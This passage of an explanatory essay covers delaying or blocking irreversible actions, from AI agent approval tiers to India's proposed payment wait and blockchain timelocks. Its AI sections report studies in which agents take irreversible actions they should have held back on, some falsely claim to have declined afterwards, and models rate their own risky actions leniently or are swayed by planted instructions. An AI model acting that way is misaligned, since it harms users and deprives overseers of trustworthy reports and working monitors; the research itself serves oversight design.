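Both methods need a list of states or goals and a way to calculate what the program could reach, which is practical in a small simulated room but not in a company. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues instead tried to learn reversibility from experience, without human labels. They trained a program to put randomly chosen pairs of events in chronological order. If the program can always tell which event came first, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change between them is probably irreversible. If the events occur in either order, the change is probably reversible.

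However, a fixed order can come from habit. If a company often creates user accounts and never disables them, its records will show the same order every time, even though an administrator could disable an account in seconds. Rare disasters cause the opposite problem, because a system that has never recorded the deletion of a main database has no examples to learn from.

Later work changed both the estimate and how it is used. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent checks whether its current state seems irreversible and calls for human help if so. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a fixed, short time ahead and applying one threshold everywhere. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate based on the agent's own experience and adds an explicit way to roll back. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to attainable utility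 but accepts any scoring function in place of the original calculation. It adjusts the strength of the penalty as results come in, which gives a statistical guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee is useful when bad outcomes are of similar size, but much less useful for protecting a treasury if one of the permitted failures could empty it.

### From scores to tools

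Stakes are simpler to assess for agents that work through software tools, because each tool has a name and somebody can record what undoes it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote such records by hand for airline, retail and telecoms customer service. Before an agent changes anything, the system searches for a sequence of tools that would reverse the change. An exact inverse scores up to 1, compensation scores less depending on what it costs, and an action with no known inverse scores 0. A sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks any change that scores below 0.8.

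On simulated airline customer-service tasks scored from 0 to 1, the system raised the average score of four out of six AI models by 0.11 to 0.18. But it improved only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry, and in retail it cut one model's score from 0.46 to 0.21. The system most often blocked that model from returning delivered goods, which may have been what the customer wanted. In a separate airline test, a cruder version that blocked practically every change raised scores by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. So the benefit may have come from blocking weak agents in general, and the search for an inverse may have added little.

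Kang and colleagues used a reversibility score to decide whether an action could happen at all. The same score can also be used to delay an action instead of blocking it. For example, an irreversible return could wait an hour, giving the customer a chance to cancel it, and then go through.

Waghmare and Sufi also rely on written records, but they let the class depend on the details of a request and on what came before it. For example, sending a message has different stakes after an agent has read confidential data. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted where each policy would have required approval. A rule that required approval for changes but not for reads covered 18 of the 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action. A rule that also took into account what the agent had already read covered all 29, with nine more interruptions across 1,209 ordinary runs. All of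 the improvement came from treating web page visits as possible leaks, so a system that treated them as harmless would lose it. A system also needs a running record to track risk that builds up over many calls.

### What AI agents do when an action is irreversible

If AI models reliably became more careful as the stakes rose, there would be less need to assess their actions from outside. Liu and colleagues tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair, but one detail is different in the second, and it means the agent should refuse or ask a question. In one such second task, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

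The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have done. They were no more careful when the task involved changing something, correctly holding back on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Some of the changes were presumably reversible, but the result gives no sign that models slow down when an error would have lasting effects. The tests date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

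In about 20% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it went ahead without objecting. In another 2.6%, or 115 runs, it gave the wrong result or took the action and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 made such false reports most often, in about one in ten of the runs that involved changes. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions made no sense. More information would not necessarily have helped, since in 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it.

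The flight example suggests that a delay can help even if no person is watching the queue. The agents noticed the contradiction, but too late. If separate software had held the cancellation for ten minutes, the agent itself could have withdrawn it. This would not help with the agents that never noticed anything wrong.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its customers' software for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged this by reading each call in context. It also rated each call's risk from 1 to 10 without fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing calls than for measuring the loss from any one of them.

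A figure as small as 0.8% is sensitive to rating errors. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, more than half of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls would be mistakes. It could also have missed many real ones. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not read the underlying data, though it checked the method against internal data where possible. In those checks, Claude sometimes reported that a human was involved when none was. It also could not always tell a real action from a test, or see whether a person reviewed the result later. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve dozens of file edits, which probably lowers the irreversible share.

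With those reservations, the figure is encouraging for designers of tiered delays. If roughly one call in 125 is irreversible, holding all such calls would leave the great majority of an agent's work untouched. Long tasks would still stop fairly often. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain products, though, so an agent that answers customers would wait far more often than one that edits code.

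### What users want to confirm

Users seem to care about irreversibility too, at least when other people can see the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

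For sending an email to a professor, the wish for approval averaged 4.65 and trust fell to 3.10, the lowest of the five tasks. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the message once it was written. The task with the highest stakes was checking which version of an assignment to submit, where a mistake could hurt a student's grade, yet the wish for approval was only 2.40 and trust was 3.80.

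Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversibility combined with outside visibility probably produced this reaction, and that high stakes alone did not. But the evidence comes from a single email task. The agent never submitted the assignment, so students could still check its choice before doing anything. Students also rated the agent's success lower on the email (3.70 against 4.80), and the worse work may have made them want more control. A better test would use the same task and vary only whether the message could be recalled.

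The study measures what people want to control, which may differ from where they stand to lose the most. Designers still have some reason to weigh outside visibility separately, because software can detect it easily. For example, checking whether a message is addressed to someone outside the company is more reliable than estimating the harm to a professor's opinion of a student.

### Who should make the assessment

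The party requesting an action usually knows the most about it, but when it rates the stakes as low, that is weak evidence that they are. A thief will describe a theft as routine, and an honest requester who has misread an invoice will probably misjudge the stakes of paying it. An AI agent can have both problems, since an attacker may plant instructions in a document the agent reads, and these can affect its rating as well as its action.

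Even without an attacker, AI models tend to judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as changing code and sending confidential documents. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when it appeared in a new conversation as material from a user.

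Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own previous step. In one set of tests on code that followed planted malicious instructions, models were five times as likely to approve the change when it appeared as their own work. Models also rated ordinary code less accurately when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. They ranked working code above faulty code 89% of the time, compared with about 99% in a new conversation. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

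Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by other people or models could easily miss this bias, because the monitor may look much better in that test than it will when it reviews its own actions.

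Asking for the rating in a new conversation is an easy improvement. Using a different model may be better still, although two models can make the same mistake about a tool, and planted instructions can influence both if both read them. The most robust arrangement lets the acting agent's rating raise the tier but never lower it. If the agent rates a deletion as more dangerous than it looks, accepting that rating does little harm.

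Toolmakers also have an interest in the rating, because people avoid tools that keep making them wait. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets makers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but it warns users not to rely on labels from sources they don't trust. Waghmare and Sufi classified 481 tools themselves, and their classifications differed from the makers' labels for 118. For 20 tools, relying on the maker's label would have skipped an approval that their classification required, and for another 41 it would have added one.

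Independent judgments of stakes can also differ. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the classifications, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement was about where an action's effects end, such as whether to count a notification that somebody might see. Assessors who answer that differently will put the same action in different tiers, so an organisation has to write down its answer before it can expect consistent ratings.

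### Actions that nobody has classified

Every system eventually receives a request that fits none of its categories. Waghmare and Sufi put such requests in their most restrictive class, and the undelayed token transfer in the CodeHawks treasury shows the danger of defaulting to the least restrictive one.

Averages understate this danger. Suppose 1% of unclassified actions could lose $1 million and the rest are harmless. If mistakes happen at random, the average loss from a bad action is $10,000, and with the earlier costs the best delay is zero. But a thief would choose from the dangerous 1%. If every bad action comes from that 1%, and one unclassified action in 1,000 is bad, the best delay is 26 hours. The case for the top tier is therefore stronger where attackers can choose which actions to request than in a system that faces only accidents.

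Cautious rules hold up many actions that should go ahead. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded. Under the rule that covered all 29 attacks, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. A laxer rule that required approval only for severe actions would have left 312 uninterrupted, but it covered just nine of the attacks. People who are constantly interrupted may start to approve everything, or rate a new tool as low-stakes to get their work done. Holding unclassified actions can also delay an urgent repair.

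Making placement in the top tier temporary can reduce these drawbacks. The action starts with the longest delay, and its arrival alerts someone other than the requester to classify it. If the reviewer moves it to a one-day tier, the day counts from the original request, so a prompt review adds no delay. The reviewer should approve a narrow description of what the action does, such as reading one named table in a database. A rule that permits any command without the word "delete" would let through harmful commands that use other words. The new classification should also apply only to the tool version the reviewer examined, because an update can change what a command does.

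## Setting amount thresholds and waits for payments

Payments are the easiest actions to sort into tiers because each request includes the amount. The designer still has to choose the amount above which payments are delayed and the length of the delay. A low threshold covers nearly all fraud but can also delay many ordinary payments, so the designer has to compare the share of fraud above the threshold with the share of ordinary payments above it.

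Suppose 90% of a bank's fraud losses and 5% of its ordinary payments are above a certain amount. Halving that amount might raise the shares to 95% and 15%. The lower line is worth having only if the extra 5% of losses justify making three times as many people wait. In general, it pays to extend a wait to a further band of amounts if

s·V > k·N

where V is the yearly fraud loss in that band, s is the share of it that the wait would prevent, N is the number of ordinary payments in the band, and k is the average cost of delaying one of them.

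### India's proposal for a one-hour wait

*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026), a discussion paper from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, covers the fraud half of this comparison for the whole country. Thieves in India now usually trick customers into sending the money themselves, which bankers call *authorised push payment* fraud, and rarely break into bank accounts. Reports of digital payment fraud rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the amount involved from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion.

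The paper proposed a compulsory one-hour wait for transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more. If a customer sent someone ₹60,000, the bank would provisionally deduct the money and hold it for an hour, during which the customer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain its suspicion and ask the customer to confirm, but the customer could still go ahead.

The wait would have covered transfers by individuals, sole traders and partnerships. Payments to merchants were exempt, largely because payment networks already let customers dispute them and get their money back. Transfers between accounts have no such procedure. The proposal thus singled out payments that are hard to reverse, then used the amount to decide which of those to delay. Recurring payments and cheques were also exempt.

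### What the loss figures show

According to the Reserve Bank of India, payments above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value. Applying those shares to the 2025 totals gives the average loss per case above and below that amount.

| Payment | Reported cases | Amount involved | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ₹10,000 | 1.54 million | ₹3.4 billion | ₹2,200 |
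| Above ₹10,000 | 1.26 million | ₹226 billion | ₹179,000 |

The average fraud above the line was about 80 times as large as the average fraud below it. This calculation assumes that the shares apply to 2025, although the paper does not date them, and that each case involved one payment. Many victims probably paid several times, which would make the average fraudulent payment smaller than the average loss. The average for small frauds is also sensitive to rounding, and would be about ₹3,000 if the larger payments made up 98% of the value instead of 98.5%.

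The 98.5% is also an upper limit on what the wait could have covered. The fraud reports seem to include every kind of digital payment, but the wait would have exempted several kinds. Even for covered payments, it would have prevented only the losses that somebody noticed in time.

In support of a separate proposal, the same paper reports that payments above ₹50,000 accounted for nearly 92% of the value lost. Lowering a threshold from ₹50,000 to ₹10,000 would cover another 6.5% of the losses, or about ₹15 billion a year. Since none of the added payments exceeds ₹50,000, there must be at least 300,000 of them a year.

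To judge the lower threshold, the central bank also needed to know how many ordinary transfers fall between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000. The paper asks readers whether ₹10,000 strikes the right balance between fraud prevention and convenience, but it doesn't give the share of ordinary transfers above either amount. It reports that the number of digital payments in India grew 38-fold over a decade while their total value little more than tripled. The average payment therefore shrank by about nine-tenths, which suggests that most payments are now small. But that average includes shop purchases, which were exempt, so it can't show how many transfers the wait would have delayed.

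Suppose 20% of ordinary transfers are above ₹10,000 and 5% are above ₹50,000. For every million transfers, a ₹50,000 threshold would delay 50,000 and cover 92% of fraud losses. Lowering the threshold to ₹10,000 would delay another 150,000 and cover a further 6.5%. Each delay above ₹50,000 would then cover about 42 times as much fraud as each delay between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000. The 20% and 5% are invented, but the direction of the result is fairly safe, because the ratio is at least 14 as long as there are at least as many ordinary transfers between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000 as above ₹50,000.

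These figures make ₹50,000 the easier threshold to defend. The ₹10,000 threshold could still be worthwhile if an hour's wait inconveniences ordinary customers very little. Rupee totals also understate the case for it, because losing even ₹30,000 can ruin a poor household. A regulator that wants to protect as many people as possible should consider the share of cases as well as the share of value. Even the ₹10,000 threshold would have left out more than half of the reported cases.

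Any threshold based on loss data also goes out of date. The average reported fraud in India rose from about ₹21,000 in 2021 to ₹95,000 in 2024, then fell to ₹82,000 in 2025. By 2024, a threshold based on the 2021 figures would have been too low or too high, depending on how ordinary payments had changed.

### Whether an hour is long enough

When a scammer tricks a bank customer into sending a payment, the person who can cancel it is the customer, who has no reason to do so until something makes them doubt the scammer's story. A treasury, by contrast, can appoint a canceller who had no part in the request.

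The Reserve Bank of India expected an enforced wait to interrupt scammers, who create urgency and keep up the pressure so that victims have no time to think. The wait would also give banks longer to spot the fraud, and visible protection might reassure people who are nervous about paying online. The paper justified the length of the wait by the "golden hour", the idea that the first hour after a fraud matters most because the money has not yet moved on. It gives no figures for how many victims realise within an hour that something is wrong.

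How long victims take to realise they have been defrauded matters more than the threshold. If their chance of realising is the same at every moment, a one-hour wait stops 63% of the frauds it covers when victims take an hour on average to realise, and 12% when they take eight hours.

Victims probably take a long time to recognize some of the most expensive scams. In a "digital arrest", scammers pose as police officers and keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days, so they can also tell the victim to ignore a warning for an hour. *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), a Business Standard editorial, cites over 21,900 complaints involving ₹6.47 billion between January and August 2026. That is about ₹295,000 per complaint, well above the average of ₹179,000 for frauds over ₹10,000.

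The paper lists practical objections too. Banks would have to build queues and cancellation systems, and customers used to instant payment might not understand why some transfers waited and others didn't. Scammers might also coach victims to use the exemptions for urgent payments and pre-approved payees. Banks would pay to build the system only once, so that cost matters less each year. The coaching problem is more serious, since a scammer who has persuaded somebody to send ₹200,000 can probably persuade them to use an exemption as well.

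The April paper described customers aged 70 or over and people with disabilities as especially vulnerable, and included a stronger check for them. A trusted person would have had to approve their transfers above ₹50,000. That person is unlikely to be under the scammer's influence, which removes the main weakness of the one-hour wait. But the payment has to wait until the trusted person is available, and someone with no legal interest in the account gains power over it.

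Another proposal, aimed at accounts that receive stolen money, would limit the usable money an account could receive to ₹2.5 million a year unless the customer had shown a need for more. Later credits would appear in the account but stay frozen until the bank was satisfied that they were genuine, and the bank would return unexplained money after about 30 days. If each fraud had been the average size of those above ₹10,000, an account would have reached the limit on the fourteenth fraud. The limit would therefore have reduced how long thieves could use one account but done little for its first 13 victims.

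### What replaced the compulsory wait

The central bank published draft rules on 23 November 2026. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that they omit the one-hour wait and the annual ceiling. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) also reports that the central bank dropped the compulsory wait.

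Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) is weak evidence that the wait survived. On 1 December, it still listed delayed credit among four safeguards under consideration, but it seems to describe the earlier proposals. The four safeguards match the options in the April paper, including the restrictions on incoming money that the draft reportedly left out. The article also uses the April term "kill switch", whereas the draft calls the feature a "stop switch". The draft is not final, however, and the public can comment until 14 December.

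Customers would get more controls in place of the wait. *RBI draft* (MK, 2026) describes limits that customers could set for each payment, each recipient and each day, and hours when a payment channel stays off. A stop switch would block all new payments that the customer starts. Most of the rules would take effect on 1 July 2027.

Trusted-person approval remained, but in a different form. It would be voluntary and open to every customer. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) reports that customers would choose the amount above which it applies. The trusted person would have one hour to respond. Deccan Chronicle reports that the bank would cancel the transfer if they didn't approve it in that time.

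If nobody responds within an hour, the payment would thus be stopped, whereas under the April proposal it would have gone through. If the trusted person is asleep, a scam fails, but so does a legitimate payment to a hospital. The trusted person also has to be harder to fool than the customer, and scammers will probably try to involve them in the story.

Voluntary protection covers only people who sign up. If the trusted person stops nine in ten scams and everyone who enrols sets the limit at ₹50,000, the check prevents about 83% of enrolled customers' losses. A compulsory one-hour delay that stopped one scam in five would prevent about 20% of everybody's losses. To match that, the voluntary check would have to enrol the people who would suffer about a quarter of all potential losses, or three-quarters if the delay stopped 63% of scams. The people most at risk may well be the least likely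 to enrol, since those who expect to be deceived are already partly protected.

The new check also covers fewer kinds of payment. Deccan Chronicle reports that it excludes transfers through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the instant system Indians use for everyday payments by phone. The April proposal exempted UPI payments to merchants but not those between individuals. A scammer could therefore avoid the trusted person by asking for the money through UPI, within that system's own limits.

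### Amount, history or suspicion

From 2012, South Korea made anyone who received ₩3 million or more in one transfer wait ten minutes before withdrawing the money from a cash machine. In 2015 it lowered the threshold to ₩1 million, roughly $700, and extended the wait to 30 minutes. The delay causes honest customers little inconvenience because the recipient can see at once that the money has arrived, and few people need it in cash within half an hour. But if the victim still believes the thief after half an hour, the thief can withdraw the money as usual.

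Vietnam's new rule is based on both the amount of a transfer and the customer's history with the recipient. According to baodautu.vn's *Tính năng chờ giao dịch giúp thoát bẫy thao túng tâm lý* (2026), the State Bank of Vietnam has given banks until 1 March 2027 to offer a wait of at least 24 hours on large transfers if the recipient has not received that much from the same customer in the past year. Customers choose the amount that counts as large. If they don't, it defaults to 400 million dong (roughly $15,000), and they can later change it or decline the service.

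The history condition avoids many holds on legitimate payments. A family paying a builder in four instalments of 500 million dong would wait a day for the first but not for the other three, if all four fell within a year. It also helps a scammer whose first large request gets through, because later payments to that account go through without a delay.

The default matters a great deal because many customers will never change it. Vietnam's default threshold of 400 million dong is more than 100 times India's proposed ₹10,000, and several times the average loss in Indian cases above ₹10,000. If Vietnamese scams are of similar size, most would fall below the default. It could still cover a large share of the money stolen, because a few very large thefts can account for much of the total. Vietnam's rule also protects customers who do nothing, unlike India's draft, which requires them to enrol.

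British banks can delay a suspicious payment of any size. Under the 2024 regulations, as summarised by the Reserve Bank of India, a bank may hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty behind the instruction. The money stays in the payer's account, and the bank must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it. It can use the time to contact the recipient's bank or the police.

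A bank that holds only suspicious payments can hold them for much longer than if it delayed every payment, without causing more waiting overall. If every hold lasts the full 72 hours and the bank wrongly suspects fewer than one legitimate payment in 72 (about 1.4%), its customers wait less in total than if every payment waited an hour. But the waiting falls on fewer people, and a three-day delay can make someone lose a house they were buying, while almost anyone can tolerate an hour.

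The longer hold protects people only if the bank is good at spotting suspicious payments. A payment that looks ordinary goes through at once, however large it is, and scammers can coach victims to make it look ordinary. A delay triggered by a fixed amount is much harder to avoid this way. But a scammer who knows the amount can ask for less, while the signs that make a bank suspicious are harder to discover.

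The delay formula combines the two approaches, because the best delay depends on the probability of fraud, p, multiplied by the possible loss, L. A payment of ₹20,000 that is 100 times as likely as usual to be fraudulent should wait as long as an ordinary payment of ₹2 million, if the other quantities are the same. A threshold based on only the amount or only the suspicion of fraud leaves out one of these factors. A bank with a decent fraud score can multiply that score by the possible loss and set its threshold on the product.

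India may move in this direction. The April paper includes a question about whether the wait should depend on the risk the payer's bank sees in each payment. The central bank is also developing a system that would give banks a risk score for the recipient before a payment goes out. Business Standard reports that India's Supreme Court has pushed for banks to suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour. The newspaper also argues that customer controls alone cannot prevent these frauds.

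### Steps and smooth curves

India's proposal was a single step, with no wait below ₹10,000 and a one-hour wait above it. The rule is easy to remember, and customers can tell in advance whether a payment will be delayed. Its main weakness is that a payment of ₹9,999 avoids the whole hour. The rule also has to specify whether the wait applies at exactly ₹10,000, an amount people are likely to send. The text of the Reserve Bank of India paper applies the wait to payments "exceeding ₹10,000", but the paper's summary table has "₹10,000 and above".

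On a smooth curve, the wait starts at zero and rises gradually with the amount, so reducing a payment slightly hardly changes the wait. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, an hour's wait costs ₹10 and victims take an hour on average to discover the fraud. The delay formula then gives a wait that rises from zero at ₹10,000 to 1.6 hours at ₹50,000, three hours at ₹200,000 and 4.6 hours at ₹1 million.

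A stepped delay should start at a higher amount than a continuous curve. At ₹10,000, the first minute of waiting is barely worthwhile and later minutes are worth less, so a full hour does more harm than good. With these numbers, a one-hour wait becomes worthwhile at about ₹16,000. If the only other option is a four-hour wait, that becomes the better choice at about ₹86,000.

The table gives the expected cost per payment. The three-tier schedule has no wait up to ₹16,000, one hour from there to ₹86,000, and four hours above that.

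| Payment | No wait | One hour | Three tiers | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹10,000 | ₹10 | ₹14 | ₹10 | ₹10 |
| ₹50,000 | ₹50 | ₹28 | ₹28 | ₹26 |
| ₹200,000 | ₹200 | ₹84 | ₹44 | ₹40 |
| ₹1 million | ₹1,000 | ₹378 | ₹58 | ₹56 |

The three tiers do nearly as well as the curve. The gap is widest at ₹86,000, where the tiers cost about a third more. A one-hour wait for every payment does much worse on large payments, so adding a second tier matters more than smoothing the steps. If fraud were ten times rarer, every line would move up tenfold and the comparison would stay the same.

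Rounding the thresholds also costs little. Starting the four-hour wait at ₹100,000 instead of ₹86,000 adds at most about ₹5 to the expected cost of any payment. Under a curve, a payment of ₹98,000 would wait two hours and 17 minutes. Software can easily calculate this and show the customer a release time, but the customer could hardly predict it. At its low end, the curve produces waits of a few minutes, too short for most people to read an alert and act on it.

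These figures assume that people don't change the amounts they send, but a bigger jump in the wait at a threshold gives them more reason to. In the CodeHawks treasury, cutting a payment from 100 ETH to 99.99 ETH shortens the wait from seven days to two. On the curve above, cutting a payment by 10% saves about six minutes. Several small increases in the wait are therefore safer than one large one, especially for the largest payments, where each successful evasion costs the most.

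Evasion also distorts the data used to review the threshold. If scammers respond to a ₹10,000 threshold by asking for ₹9,900, fraud above the threshold falls and the wait appears to work. The regulator should look at total losses instead, and check whether payments have started to cluster just below the threshold. Some of that clustering will come from honest customers who want their money to arrive immediately.

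Making the wait rise gradually with the amount removes the incentive to trim a payment, but not the incentive to split it. A sender could still move ₹1 million with no wait by making 100 payments of ₹10,000.

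## Setting waits for changes to code, permissions and rules

Delays based only on the amount sent don't protect against a request that hands over control without moving money. Suppose the wallet in the CodeHawks contest also owns a lending program that holds $5 million, and a thief gets three signers to approve a call that makes him the program's new owner. The call sends 0 ETH, so the wallet puts it in the lowest tier and runs it immediately, although it would delay a payment of 1 ETH (about $1,500) by a day. The thief can then replace the program's code and take the $5 million.

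The CodeHawks contest entry *Timelock based only on ETH value* describes this flaw and suggests repairs. The lead judge rejected the entry for poor quality, but the code it reprints does calculate the delay from the amount alone. In one suggested repair, the proposer attaches a minimum delay to each request, and the contract applies the longer of that and the amount-based delay. This helps an honest proposer who knows that a call is dangerous, but a thief would set the minimum to zero. The entry also suggests longer delays for a list of sensitive destinations. That is harder to evade, but one destination may accept both harmless calls, such as changing a display name, and dangerous ones, such as changing the owner.

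A better rule sorts these calls by the power they use, and does not let the requester choose the class.

### Delays for each function and role

A blockchain program has *functions*, which are operations that other accounts can call, such as creating new tokens or changing the program's owner. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* guide describes AccessManager, a program that controls who may call which functions across a group of programs. An administrator assigns each restricted function to one *role* and gives roles to accounts. Each account receives an execution delay with its role, which works like a timelock on that account's calls.

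Two accounts with the same role can have different delays. A wallet that needs five signatures could create tokens immediately, while a single employee's account waits a day. This makes sense if the wallet is less likely to make a bad request. But users who want to know how much notice they will get have to check every account in the role, because a thief needs to take over only the one with the shortest delay. A draft standard, *ERC-8306*, attaches the delay to the role, so users need to check only one delay.

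Appointing somebody to a role can also be dangerous, because a thief who controlled an administrator's account could give an accomplice the token-creating role with no execution delay. AccessManager therefore allows a separate delay on new appointments. The guide's example uses 24 hours for the appointment and five hours for execution. If an administrator appoints an account at noon on Monday, it receives the role at noon on Tuesday and can create tokens at 5 p.m. that day at the earliest. Removing an account from a role takes effect immediately, according to OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* reference manual.

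Each role can have its own guardian, who can cancel any call that a member of the role has scheduled. By default, the administrators are the guardians of every role. A project that keeps this default has no independent guardian if a thief takes over an administrator's account.

The administrators also control every restricted function that nobody has assigned to a role. This is a sensible default for unclassified actions, but it covers only functions that the programmer marked as restricted. If the programmer forgets to mark the function that replaces the code, AccessManager does not protect it.

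Changing which role can call a function can be as powerful as calling it. An administrator could bypass a long delay on replacing code by moving the code-replacement function to a role whose only member has no delay. OpenZeppelin's documents conflict on whether such a move is itself delayed. The guide describes an adjustable delay on changes to a program's settings, but the reference manual lists reassigning a function among the changes that need no delay. A project should set this delay explicitly and test that it works before relying on it.

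Sorting actions by function also doesn't account for their size. Creating ten tokens uses the same function as creating ten billion, so AccessManager gives both calls the same delay if the same account makes them. A project can fix this by calculating a second delay from the amount and applying the longer of the two.

OpenZeppelin suggests that a few days may be enough for users to check the creation of new tokens, but that replacing a program's code may need weeks or months. One reason may be that code is harder to check. A reviewer can read the number of tokens and the recipient in a minute, while a fault in new code may take days to find. The stakes may be high in both cases, since unlimited new tokens can make the existing ones worthless. With $10 million at risk and the other figures in the delay formula as before, increasing the average detection time from eight hours to three days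 raises the best delay from 44 hours to about ten days.

### Separate routes for proposals

Organisations that decide by vote can put proposals through processes with different waits. For example, Aave, a lending service run by votes of its token holders, has two programs that carry out approved proposals.

| Program | Powers | Voting period | Timelock after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Executor | Listing assets, changing lending settings, managing the treasury | 3 days | 1 day |
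| Long Executor | Upgrading the voting tokens, changing the voting system and its permissions, changing the executors and timelocks | 10 days | 7 days |

The Long Executor handles any change that could affect the power to vote or make proposals. Its proposals also need more votes and a larger winning margin. An earlier Aave proposal, *[ARFC] Aave Governance. Adjust Level 2 requirements (long-executor)*, says that the systems under the Short Executor are highly critical too, but do not directly affect governance.

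Aave's rule does not sort changes only by the size of the possible loss. If Aave listed a worthless token as collateral, holders of that token could borrow valuable assets against it and never repay them, yet the listing would need only the one-day timelock. Aave's own token holders could still vote to limit the damage. But if a hostile change took away their voting power, they could not reverse it or correct any later mistake. This is a good reason for the longer wait, though it doesn't show that one day is enough for everything else.

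The timelock is only part of the notice the public gets. *[ARFC] Governance Framework v2* (TokenLogic, 2026) proposed cutting Aave's standard process from 19 days to 13 while keeping the two executors. The 13 days consist of a four-day discussion, a four-day preliminary vote, a one-day pause, the three-day binding vote and the one-day timelock. Proposers formally submit the exact instructions only after the preliminary vote, so reviewers are guaranteed only the last five days to check them. If Aave already lists an asset, adding it to another of its markets can take as little as five days in total.

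Aave lets committees called stewards make smaller changes without a full vote. The Risk Steward can double a limit on deposits or loans, but must then wait 72 hours before changing that limit again. The Freezing Steward can stop new deposits and loans in an asset immediately, but only a vote can allow them again. Users mainly lose some business when an asset is frozen, whereas unfreezing it could expose them to a theft.

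Polkadot, a blockchain whose token holders vote on its software and treasury, has many more routes for proposals. According to the Polkadot Blockchain Academy, each proposal specifies an operation and an *origin*, the authority under which the operation would run. Each origin has a track with its own voting periods, approval thresholds and minimum wait before an approved proposal takes effect. In an example from Polkadot's documentation, a software upgrade uses the powerful Root origin and faces longer periods and stricter thresholds than a small treasury payment. Treasury payments have several tracks, sorted by size.

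Polkadot and Aave both use permissions to enforce how proposals are sorted. A software upgrade submitted on Polkadot's track for small payments fails because that track has no authority to change the software. Similarly, Aave's Short Executor has no power over the voting system. A thief therefore gains nothing by describing a dangerous proposal as routine. The contest entry lacks this protection because it lets the proposer choose the minimum.

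A more powerful class of change still must not have a shorter wait than a weaker one. ChaosDAO (2023) pointed out in *RFC-0020* that support for a proposal on Polkadot's treasurer track had to hold for only three hours before the proposal passed. On the other treasury tracks, this confirmation period rose with the power of the track. ChaosDAO proposed at least 48 hours for the treasurer track. Somebody who wanted to rob the treasury would look for such an exception. A designer can find these exceptions by listing the classes in order of power and checking whether the wait ever gets shorter.

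Polkadot also has a faster route for proposals approved by a group of experts, the Technical Fellowship. According to the documentation of Kusama, a related network with the same system, these proposals have shorter periods than those on the Root track. Expert review can justify the shorter periods because it lowers the probability that a proposal is harmful. But if the experts miss a problem, everyone else has less time to find it.

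Arbitrum divides proposals into constitutional ones, which change its constitution or core software, and ordinary ones, such as treasury payments. Ordinary proposals need fewer votes, and a payment from funds held on Arbitrum can go out after a single wait there. An upgrade to the core software must wait on Arbitrum, go through the roughly 6.4-day dispute period for messages to Ethereum, and then wait again on Ethereum.

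Under this rule, a very large payment can take effect sooner than a minor software change, even though the payment could easily do more harm. But a payment can lose no more than the amount paid, while reviewers may need days to establish that a software change is minor. A treasury with very large payments would do better to sort them by amount as well, as Polkadot does.

### Waits that grow with objections

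A wait set by fixed classes doesn't depend on how people react to a particular proposal. Lido accepts deposits of ether, earns rewards on them by helping to run Ethereum, and gives depositors a token called stETH as a receipt. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's code and settings, so stETH holders could lose their deposits to a harmful change they had no vote on. Since mid-2025, stETH holders have been able to lengthen the wait before a change by locking their tokens in a separate program as a protest. Lido calls this *dual governance*.

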